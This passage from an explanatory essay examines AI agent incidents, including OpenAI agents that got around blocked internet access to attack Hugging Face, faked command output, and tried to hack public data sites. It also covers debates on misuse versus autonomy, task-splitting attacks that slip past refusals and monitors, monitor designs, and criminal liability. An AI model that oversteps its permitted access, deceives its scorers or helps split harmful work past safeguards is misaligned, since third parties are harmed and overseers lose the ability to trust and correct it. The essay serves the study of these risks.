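Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is convincing for the research model, which stopped once it understood its mistake, but less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic said Opus 4.7 kept going because it believed the real company was part of the challenge, but reported that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

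An agent that acts on a false belief may use means that nobody intended. It is misaligned in that sense, but it may have no tendency to act against its instructions. The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of such a tendency, because the agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew the target was out of bounds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then detected unusual data transfers on July 28 during a routine cyber test, according to its *Incident Report*. It had switched off some safety filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had no barrier to break through. According to Scientific American, the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Agents had sent malicious files to real people, and in one case tried to get a software maintainer to accept their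 code. The maintainer rejected it, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

### Break-in attempts during ordinary research

All of these agents had been told to attack something, but the cases that came out in September make it harder to blame the task.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied the public records of a service that scans web pages for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The study, published by the research organization Transluce, found three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

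The agents appear to have been answering ordinary research questions, and they tried hacking after normal ways of getting the data failed. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three attempts had worked, but their records were incomplete. The day after the study appeared, Kovacs reported that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government information (*OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, 2026).

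A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts. In the clearer case, on June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to get past its filters. The requests match a question in a published test of web research, so the agents were probably trying to find out which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial bullying. The other attempt targeted Library and Archives Canada, and the researchers could not confidently attribute it to OpenAI.

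The New York Times also investigated and reported "at least four additional incidents" in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack websites without instructions to do so, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). A second Times story, reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), covered incidents that took place without OpenAI's knowledge at the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

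Not all of these incidents were break-ins. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that the models accessed only public information from the SEC and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they used SEC credentials or changed any of the agency's data.

These attempts took far longer to trace than the attack on Hugging Face. The agents made them in May and June, and outsiders revealed them in September. A few odd requests to a public website attract much less attention than a stolen password, and the website's owner has little reason to ask whether a person or an agent sent them.

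### An AI acting on its own, or a human error?

Some people see the Hugging Face attack as an AI system going after a real company on its own initiative. Others see it as OpenAI taking the safeguards off a powerful hacking tool and failing to monitor it. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the incident far from the worst kind of AI misbehavior, partly because OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the guardrails. The other cases help judge between these readings because they differ in what people had asked for and which safeguards people had switched off.

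| Case | Was the task to attack something? | Were safeguards reduced? | Internet access | Did agents recognize that they had gone too far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Yes, practice programs | Yes | Blocked, but agents got around it | Many did and continued; a few refused |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Yes, fictional targets | Yes, though safety training remained | Open by mistake | One model continued, one reasoned its doubts away, one stopped |
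| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, in a cyber test | Yes | Open on purpose | Unclear |
| Data research, May and June | No | Unknown | Limited, but agents got around it | Unknown |

There is plenty of evidence of human error at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, and it restarted the tests three days later. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

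OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models became over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when OpenAI gave them the same instructions and controls as its customers' versions. Both figures come from OpenAI alone, which has an interest in showing that the products it sells are safer than the models it tests. The outside review did not cover how well safeguards work, although METR thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

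These failures explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they went to Hugging Face. OpenAI had lowered the models' resistance to hacking so that they would attack practice programs, and it had told them which weakness to use, but the agents themselves decided to attack a company. A hundredfold drop also still leaves some cases, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, any of which could share what it found with the rest.

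The agents' efforts to hide their cheating support the same conclusion. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% faked the output of some commands. METR found only small tests of the technique, and the reasoning it saw was about deceiving the automated scorer. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, this behavior was well outside anything OpenAI had asked for, and a missing filter doesn't explain it.

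Training probably accounts for some of it. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and that it had sometimes been accidentally rewarded for doing so. The model had also shared data with other agents without permission more often. METR did not examine this, so this finding also relies on OpenAI's own account.

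If that is right, the agents tended to overstep their instructions because of how people had trained them, so the human error began well before the test and the two readings are compatible. Turning the filters back on would make such a tendency less dangerous but wouldn't remove it. The data research cases could show how much of it remains when nobody has asked for an attack, but no one outside OpenAI has published those agents' instructions or reasoning.

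## Can misuse and autonomy still be told apart when the agent chooses the means?

When someone tells an AI agent to extort money and the agent works out how, the case involves both misuse and autonomy. The two are still distinguishable, because wanting a crime committed is different from choosing how to commit it, but they no longer work as separate categories for classifying whole incidents.

Autonomy can mean an ability to act alone, which is compatible with misuse. When people contrast autonomy with misuse, they usually mean a tendency to act against instructions.

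### Where the distinction comes from

By 2019 it was common to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Automated phishing is an example of misuse, while a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings is an example of an accident.

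Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed a lot, because both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. Better engineering alone would not have removed the competitive pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural cause.

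Delegation makes the last step before the harm an even worse guide to whether a case is human misuse or autonomous behavior. In 2019, a person who misused an AI system was normally close to the harm, since someone had to act on what the system produced. An extortionist who hands the whole job to an agent may act only once, at the beginning.

The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary and intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper adds mistakes, where the system doesn't know it is causing harm, and structural risks, where no single person or system is at fault.

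Shah and colleagues say their list of risk areas is "not a categorization", and for mixed cases they recommend combining the safeguards from each area. They leave open whether some mixtures need safeguards of their own. They also point out that misalignment is a property of the system, so investigators can in principle find it by examining the model alone, while misuse depends on the setting. An agent that scans a server for weaknesses behaves the same way for a hired security tester as for an extortionist.

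The literature on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human control altogether, makes a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates systems that someone designed or instructed to undermine control from systems that do so without such instructions. Loss of control is the outcome people most associate with autonomy, but it could also begin with a malicious user.

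### The case against the distinction

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction. He argues that as AI systems change from tools into agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something autonomously, and everything after that instruction will look much like the work of a misaligned agent.

He also thinks the defenses overlap. Monitoring users for crime takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models for misbehavior. Checking whether a model will suddenly switch aims is similar to looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger someone planted in it. An AI sending another AI a message that makes it misbehave is technically close to a person jailbreaking a model.

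Ngo argues that for governments, it matters more who is involved. Releasing powerful models openly looks dangerous if terrorists are the main biological threat, but it might help the defenders if the threat is a state's military, which will have such models anyway. He therefore prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He thinks we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of such a coalition.

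The attack on Hugging Face supports the first part of this argument, since the company had a log of the agents' actions and still could not tell whether a criminal had sent them. But the distinction is worth keeping because the opening instruction, though a tiny part of the record, changes what everyone should do next. Once it was clear that nobody had ordered the attack, the problem lay in OpenAI's training and testing. If an extortionist had ordered it, there would have been an account to close and a person to arrest. Ngo's coalitions must also be seeking power, and someone who wants $50,000 from an accounting firm probably isn't.

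In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects for a different reason. He thinks most existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, fits neither category. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses negligent developers, while "misuse" suggests a malicious person who intended the outcome. Krueger expects something closer to climate change, in which fairly ordinary people accept a risk to everyone for their own benefit.

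Several readers defended the distinction in the comments. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and saw a "pretty solid" line between an AI doing what its designers intended and an AI doing something they never wanted. Krueger answered that intentions are perhaps "best thought of as incomplete specifications".

For delegated crime, that answer is more of a problem than the original complaint. An extortion campaign has a villain, so "misuse" describes it well enough. But someone who types "extort money from businesses" has no view on most of what the agent will do, so there may be no good answer to whether he intended a particular step.

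David Manheim argues that autonomy is a matter of degree and illustrates this with four imagined systems in 2028. A financial firm's trading model breaks securities law while following its instructions. A militant group's model kidnaps someone while preparing a blackmail plot. A model escapes from a laboratory after testers ask it to build an autonomous version of itself. A system whose builders tell it to choose its own goals ends up controlling almost all the world's capital. The last comes closest to a self-directed agent, but it is also doing what its builders asked. Manheim concludes that asking whether a system is really autonomous is mostly a distraction.

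His examples do show that misuse and autonomy are not opposite ends of a single scale. Only the militant group is malicious, and its model is neither the most nor the least independent of the four. So each case seems to raise two questions that have to be answered separately: whether anyone wanted the harm, and how much the system decided.

### The case for keeping it

Distinguishing misuse from misalignment is still useful in practice because some safeguards work against only one of them. Checking customers' identities doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for honest customers, and a user who wants the crime can approve each step when asked. Ngo is right that monitoring helps with both risks, and Shah and colleagues include it in their plans for both, along with access controls. But the access controls restrict people in the misuse plan and the model in the misalignment plan.

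A stronger reason, from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, is that reducing one risk can increase the other. They discuss hypothetical systems that surpass humans at virtually every intellectual task. A criminal could hardly carry out a long plan with such a system unless it reliably did what he wanted, and alignment techniques provide that reliability. So a technique that stops the system from pursuing its own aims may also make it more useful to people with bad aims.

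They apply this to the training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. Harmlessness is meant to counteract this, but jailbreaks and further training can defeat it. Another safety goal, corrigibility, means that people can correct a system after building it, but this also lets them redirect it toward a crime.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be hard to misuse, although greater agency also raises the risk from misalignment. They expect less capable agents to remain vulnerable, and to do more damage when misused because their agency lets them pursue a dangerous objective on their own. The agents in the documented criminal campaigns are closer to this less capable kind.

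They don't think the trade-off is unavoidable, and they acknowledge that much of this is speculative. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying liability would probably reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. But the mechanism behind the trade-off doesn't depend on superhuman systems. Training that keeps an agent on track through a long programming job should also keep it on track through a long extortion campaign. Someone who treated misuse and misalignment as one risk could easily see that training as purely beneficial.

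### Four tests

Most of these arguments reduce to four tests for whether a case is misuse or autonomy. The tests can be applied to the four versions of the extortion campaign, in which the user directs every step, picks the victim and the sum but not the methods, states only the criminal goal, or asks for something lawful.

One test is whose intent the harm serves. In the three criminal versions, it serves the user's intent, because he wanted someone extorted. The user who asked for $100,000 by the end of the month wanted the money, but no person wanted the extortion. Whether the agent then had a goal of its own is disputed. In comments collected for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant wrote that a subtask an AI creates to serve a human goal is "still an AI goal", while others argued that AI has no true goals. The intent test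 does not require settling this dispute, since it depends only on what people wanted. However, evidence of intent can be hard to get, because a victim rarely sees the instruction.

Another test is how much of the harmful act the instruction contains. A user who directs every step settles all six decisions in an operation. A user who picks the victim and the sum settles four: the goal, the victim, the demand and, because the job ends with that one firm, when to stop. A user who states only the criminal goal settles one, and a user whose goal is lawful settles none. On this count, stating only the criminal goal is much closer to asking for something lawful than to directing the crime.

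But the count treats the six decisions as equal, even though the decision to extort someone is what makes the others criminal. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Position*, a paper on the security of AI agents, by checking separately whether the agent's objective is authorized and whether each action serves that objective. Breaking into the accounting firm's server serves the extortionist's objective, so it passes the check on actions, but the objective fails the check on authorization.

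The counterfactual test is whether the agent would have done the same thing without a malicious user. In the three criminal versions it probably wouldn't have, since it would have had no reason to approach the accounting firm. In the lawful version it did the same thing with no malicious user involved. A developer can investigate this without identifying the criminal. It can give the same model a lawful goal many times and count how often the model commits a crime. For some models, the count may well be above zero. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes blackmail among the control-undermining behaviors that AI systems have shown in controlled experiments.

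Such experiments have a serious limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests would wrongly appear to need a malicious user before it commits a crime. The answer can also differ between parts of the same crime. For example, an agent might extort people only when prompted but use any password it comes across, whatever its task. In that case, only the extortion would depend on the malicious user.

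The last test is which safeguard would have stopped the harm. Refusing the request or closing the account would have stopped all three criminal versions, but the developer had no reason to do either when the user's goal was lawful. In that case, better training or tighter permissions could have stopped the agent. Requiring the user to approve any contact with other people's systems could also have stopped it, but this would not have stopped an extortionist, who would have given approval.

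Monitoring the agent's actions could work in every version. After the extortion campaign of summer 2025, Anthropic closed the attacker's accounts and built a screening tool and a new detection method for similar activity, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). Closing accounts only helps against bad users, whereas a tool that recognizes extortion in progress should in principle work no matter who intended it. The safeguard test is therefore useful for deciding what to build, but it is poor at classifying cases when the same safeguard would have stopped all of them. If the criminal runs a downloaded model on his own hardware, the developer may have no safeguard that could stop him.

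| Test | User directs every step | User picks the victim and the sum | User states only the criminal goal | User states a lawful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intent does the harm serve? | User's | User's | User's | No person's |
| How many of the six decisions does the instruction contain? | Six | Four (goal, victim, demand, when to stop) | One (goal) | None |
| Would the agent have done it without a malicious user? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
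| Which safeguards could have stopped it? | Refusal, account closure, monitoring | Refusal, account closure, monitoring | Refusal, account closure, monitoring | Training, permissions, user approval, monitoring |

The tests give the same answer when the user directs every step, which is misuse, and when the agent chooses harmful means to a lawful goal, which is misalignment. They give different answers when the user states only a criminal goal and the agent chooses the means. His intent, the fact that the harm would not have happened without his request, and the value of closing his account all indicate misuse, but his instruction specified very little of what the agent did.

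The two measures can give different results because the number of decisions left to the agent reflects its ability to act alone, while the counterfactual test concerns its tendency to cause harm unprompted. An agent can be highly capable of acting alone and have no such tendency. This campaign is therefore fully a case of misuse, even though the agent carried it out with a high degree of autonomy.

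"Make money, I don't care how" is a harder case. The user did not ask for a crime but didn't rule one out, so it is unclear whether the extortion serves the user's intent. Here the counterfactual test is probably the most informative. If the agent rarely turns to crime when someone asks it to make money lawfully, the user's indifference led to the extortion. If it often does, the fault lies largely in the model.

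### When the agent does what the criminal did not want

The hardest case is an agent that serves a criminal user's goal by means he didn't want. Suppose the user tells the agent to extort money from businesses but leave hospitals alone, perhaps because attacks on them draw more police attention. Several firms refuse to pay. The agent then breaks into a hospital, threatens to publish patients' records, collects $200,000 and sends it to the user.

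The hospital is a victim of misuse, because the user set out to extort someone and the agent did it for him. The agent is also misaligned with its user, because he had excluded hospitals and it attacked one anyway.

Each test now points to both misuse and autonomy. The user intended extortion, but the agent chose a victim against the user's wishes. The instruction called for the crime but prohibited this instance of it. Without a malicious user, the agent probably wouldn't have extorted anyone, but it might still have ignored a limit on a lawful task, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

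Misuse and autonomous behavior differ most in the safeguards they require. Closing the user's account would have prevented the whole campaign. Training the agent to respect its user's limits would have protected the hospital, but it would also have given the user a more dependable tool for extorting everyone else. This is a small-scale example of the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

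Manheim's kidnapping example is a more extreme version. The militant group tells its model to plan how to blackmail a government and to present the plan before carrying it out. The model decides it needs a trial run and arranges for a stranger to be abducted. The group then rejects the plan, shuts the model down and erases the logs, without learning that the stranger is locked in a room with no food or water. Manheim calls this an "accident during misuse".

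In the discussion of Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger suggested counting such overlaps as accidents. He argued that what people wanted from an AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it, as when someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI. This rule fits the kidnapping fairly well, because the group got nothing it wanted, but it doesn't fit the hospital case, because the user got his money. Even with the kidnapping, calling it an accident leaves out the important fact that the stranger would have been safe if nobody had tried to blackmail a government.

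Real cases will usually be less clear, because criminals rarely list everything they don't want. The agent Alex defaced a victim's bot. There is no sign that anyone ordered this, but Alex's user may have been delighted. If a user would have accepted a method had he thought of it, the agent has only filled a gap in his instructions, and it seems wrong to call the agent misaligned with him. Asking him afterward won't establish whether he would have accepted it, since he has an obvious reason to deny wanting the worst of what happened.

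An agent can also fail its user through incompetence. In the JadePuffer attack of June 2026, the agent never saved the key to the encrypted data. This was against the operator's interests if he wanted victims to keep paying, but the agent may have written bad code, which would not be evidence of a tendency to act against instructions.

### Misaligned with whom?

An agent that obeys an extortionist is aligned with him but misaligned with its developer, so a claim that an agent is misaligned should specify with whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as possibilities, depending on the context. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this person or group the "alignment target".

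The agent that attacks the hospital and the one that turns to extortion when someone asks it for $100,000 are both misaligned with their users and developers. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* calls for agents aligned with the intentions of users and developers, users' well-being and the norms of society, but no agent can meet all of these requirements when its user is a criminal.

Shah and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by always measuring misalignment against the developer's intent. Oddly, an agent that knowingly extorts a firm on a user's orders then fits their definitions of both misuse and misalignment. Calling the agent misaligned makes sense as a judgment on the developer's training, which was supposed to make it refuse, but it gives no reason to think that the agent would ever act against a user's instructions.

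Much depends on the word "knowingly", which they interpret broadly. An AI system knows the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason from what is in the model or its training. It doesn't know about circumstances nobody has told it about. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral.

A criminal who controls what the agent knows can therefore affect whether it counts as misaligned. If he hides his purpose well enough, the case is only misuse. The extortionist of summer 2025 told Claude Code that it was doing authorized security testing. That story could explain why an agent would scan a network for weaknesses, but it is much harder to believe as a reason for writing a ransom note.

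## Who knows the plan when it is split into harmless-looking tasks?

A criminal can hide his purpose from an AI agent without lying to it, by dividing the operation into tasks that each look ordinary, so that no single request reveals it.

Safety training can only affect how a model responds to the information it has. Each running copy of a model, or instance, normally sees only its own conversation, so one instance can have all the details of a crime while another instance of the same model has none. It therefore matters who knows the whole plan: the user alone, an agent that directs other agents, or an agent that hires people.

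### A person divides the work

If the user divides the work himself and gives each task to a fresh instance, only he knows the plan. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt drew attention to this problem in 2024 by showing that people could misuse combinations of models that were each safe on their own.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting helps an attacker by testing two harmful goals on nine models. When they put all the tasks into one request, 18.7% of attempts succeeded on average. Spreading the same tasks over several turns of one conversation raised this to 26%, and using separate sessions raised it to 37.4%. An attempt counted as a success once it produced about half of what the goal required, so some successes would have left an attacker with much of the work still to do. For a few models, including GPT-5.4, splitting made no meaningful difference.

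Refusal still helps here because it forces the user to do the planning. In this experiment, an expert had divided the work in advance, which many criminals couldn't do. But a model can't refuse a request because of its purpose if nothing in the request indicates that purpose. A model that refused everything that might contribute to a crime would also refuse a lot of ordinary programming.

### An agent divides the work

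The user can also leave the planning to an orchestrator, an agent that breaks a goal into tasks and passes them to subagents. According to Anthropic, the espionage group GTG-10007 routinely worked this way, with a lead agent assigning parts of the job to many subagents at once. Unless the user has lied to it, the orchestrator knows what the operation is for, so one AI instance could recognize the crime and refuse.

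The orchestrator matters a great deal because the subagents hardly ever refuse. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that the orchestrator made almost all the refusals in one such system. They then retested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but carried out as a subagent. It caused harm in 28% of the tasks when given the original instructions again. When given the orchestrator's full list of subtasks instead, it caused harm in 79%, so seeing all the subtasks together usually wasn't enough for it to recognize the danger.

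The orchestrator also refused fewer tasks when it had to divide the work very finely, refusing 5 of 80 compared with 15 when it handed over each job whole. Ding and colleagues think describing a whole job in one instruction makes the risk more visible to the orchestrator. But the users' instructions in their study were all harmless, and the danger came from things like phishing pages or from the result of the task. The study is therefore better evidence that splitting hides danger in general than that it hides a criminal's intent.

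Relying on the orchestrator to refuse also works only if it has safety training. In an experiment in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator was a model that anyone can download, and the subagents were instances of the more capable GPT-5.2. The downloadable model alone solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises. When it supervised GPT-5.2, the pair solved between 37% and 40%, although the subagents never saw the full task.

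An earlier study with the same lead author found a similar effect in biology. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weaker models can't answer. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, and about 45% when a small, unrestricted model split up the questions and combined the replies. Splitting made answers to harmless questions worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals.

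A criminal can therefore run the only instance that knows the plan on his own computer, where its developer can't see it. The developer of the stronger model sees only the separate tasks, and may not be able to tell whether a person or another agent divided the work, because the requests could look the same. Ordinary software can also contain part of the plan, as it did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

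### An agent hires people

Agents can also pass tasks to humans. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that plan a crime and hire people through online job platforms to do the physical parts. The agent may be the only one who knows the whole plan. The people it hires may not realize they are taking part in a crime, and their guilt likely depends on whether they do.

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could pay people to run errands. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of its tasks. Of these, 99 were posted through channels meant for software, although people can use those channels too. The site's own data labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them. They also saw only the task description. One task was to bring a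 cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and a worker could not tell from a request like that whether it was part of a larger plan.

Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents using it in ways their users hadn't approved. A criminal's agent hiring unwitting helpers is therefore still mostly hypothetical.

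The hiring agent can refuse if it knows what the errand is for. If it goes ahead, the hired person is another possible check, and in some ways a better one than a subagent, because a person can look around, ask questions and call the police. But someone given only a short description of a dull errand has little reason to do any of this.

The marketplace could screen tasks before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on 303 tasks and flagged 52, only one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after labeling those tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also look for suspicious content, such as a request to create accounts in bulk, so an innocent-looking errand would pass.

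### Monitors that connect the pieces

In addition to refusal, developers use monitors, separate programs that read what users and agents do and flag anything harmful. These are often language models. A monitor that reads too little can miss the larger plan, just as a subagent can. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that monitors caught fewer malicious computer tasks than openly malicious prompts, probably because individual actions lack the context that would show their purpose. Newer monitors are designed to see more of that context.

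One approach is to have a monitor judge a whole sequence of actions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of such a monitor on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most versions caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. But even the best version raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only about half of the cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful.

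These monitors also flagged many cases in which the agent went on to refuse, between 28% and 48% of them for most monitors. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm, which makes sense if the monitor is meant to detect dangerous behavior by the agent. But a user who asks for help with a crime is worth flagging even if the agent refuses, if the aim is to detect human misuse, so the error rate depends partly on the monitor's purpose.

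A split operation may never appear in full in one transcript, so other monitors track each user across requests. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. They measured how often a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. With the stronger of two models, the score rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's requests.

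Isak and Dressman propose tracking what users have obtained instead of what they seem to want. Experts list the components that each type of harm requires. Their system, Magnet, checks every session for these components, adds any it finds to the user's record, and flags the user once the record covers enough of a list. Lying about the purpose makes no difference, and harmless requests can't push earlier evidence out. But the experts have to think of the harm in advance, and someone who does the same things for a good reason will build up the same record.

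The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues also works across accounts, grouping similar requests from different users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the worst examples together. In a simulation with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%. Harmful conversations presumably make up a much smaller share of real traffic, so the advantage in practice could be smaller.

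The researchers also had six people attack this monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts. Repetition may also expose many real operations. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity in the GTG-1002 campaign eventually triggered detection.

### The cost to everyone else

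A monitor that checks requests one at a time can discard each one immediately. But Magnet needs a lasting record of what each user has obtained, and the cross-account monitor compares each user's requests with those of strangers. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and nearly all of the users it monitors have done nothing wrong. Professional security testers would probably look the most suspicious.

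A low false-alarm rate can also affect many people. When the cross-account monitor caught 66% of campaigns, it wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would be about 15,000 of them.

Monitoring by account also assumes that the provider knows whose account it is. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would reduce privacy further and wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic found criminals using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and one politically motivated hacking campaign used them for a month. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, so a monitor could gather evidence against the victim of the theft.

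Criminals can also spread the tasks across several companies' models. To see the whole operation, the companies would have to pool their customers' conversations, a drastic step. *BinaryShield* (2025) describes a more modest one, in which separate services exchange coded fingerprints of attacks without revealing the prompts. But a service has to detect an attack before it can share a fingerprint, and a well-split operation may contain no request that looks like an attack.

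No such arrangement covers a model that a criminal downloads and runs himself. The surveillance falls mainly on people who stay with the monitored services, while a careful criminal can plan elsewhere. Monitoring is still useful as long as downloadable models can't do the hardest work, because some of the tasks then have to go through a monitored service.

### Knowledge and the line between misuse and autonomy

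The less an agent knows about the operation, the more the case resembles ordinary misuse. If only the user knows the plan, each agent is doing an acceptable task whose purpose it can't see. Even if an agent works for hours without supervision, that shows only that it can act alone, not that it tends to cause harm or disobey. The system isn't knowingly causing harm, so under Shah and colleagues' definitions the case is misuse, not misalignment.

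Someone has to know the goal to divide up the work, so a user who hides it from every agent must do much of the planning himself. To delegate that planning too, he has to tell at least one agent the criminal goal or invent a convincing substitute. If that agent understands the goal and goes ahead, either its safety training failed or someone removed it. The subagents may be copies of the same model, but their compliance with harmless-looking tasks is much weaker evidence about that training.

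In the attack on Hugging Face, unlike a crime that only the user understands, no person knew there was a plan. The agents divided the work among themselves, and many of them knew that the target was out of bounds.

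## Who is guilty when the agent plans the crime?

A user who tells an AI agent to commit a crime is nearly always guilty of that crime, even if the agent worked out the whole plan. It is much less clear who is guilty when the agent commits a worse crime than the user wanted, or commits a crime when nobody asked for one.

Much of this is prediction. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, noted in August 2026 that no court had decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes a break-in. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about human helpers, a computer worm and a poisoned apple.

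### What a crime requires

A crime normally requires a wrongful act and mens rea, which is the mental state the law sets for that crime, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If the crime involves a result, such as a death, prosecutors must also prove that the act caused it.

The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, ranks mental states on four levels. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, use this ranking to discuss AI. Suppose a user's extortion agent breaks into a hospital:

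- The user acted with purpose if he wanted it to attack a hospital.
- He acted with knowledge if he only wanted money but was practically certain that it would attack one.
- He was reckless if he knew of a serious risk and ran the agent anyway, without a good reason.
- He was negligent if he never thought about the risk but a reasonable person would have.

English law does not treat knowledge of a result as a separate level of fault, but a jury may find that someone intended a result he knew was virtually certain.

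A single crime can require different mental states for different parts. Under one provision of US computer crime law, for example, the defendant must break in intentionally but need only cause the damage recklessly. This distinction matters a lot for whether OpenAI could face charges over Hugging Face.

In English law, another person's free and informed choice usually breaks the chain of causation between an act and its result, because people answer for their own choices. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a drug dealer was not guilty of manslaughter when his customer injected himself and died. A user who typed one line and left the rest to an AI agent could try to argue that the agent's choices broke the chain in the same way, but the reason for the rule doesn't apply to an agent, which can't answer for its choices.

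### Why the agent counts as an instrument

An AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime under current law because it has no legal personhood. It is legally property, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, so nobody can prosecute it.

That also rules out most of the charges prosecutors use when people commit crimes together. Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to commit a crime. Accomplice rules punish someone for helping with another person's crime. Coco (2026) argues in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that if a fully autonomous system carried out the whole act, there would be no crime for anyone to have helped with. He is writing about war crimes and other international offenses, but accomplice rules in English and US law have much the same structure.

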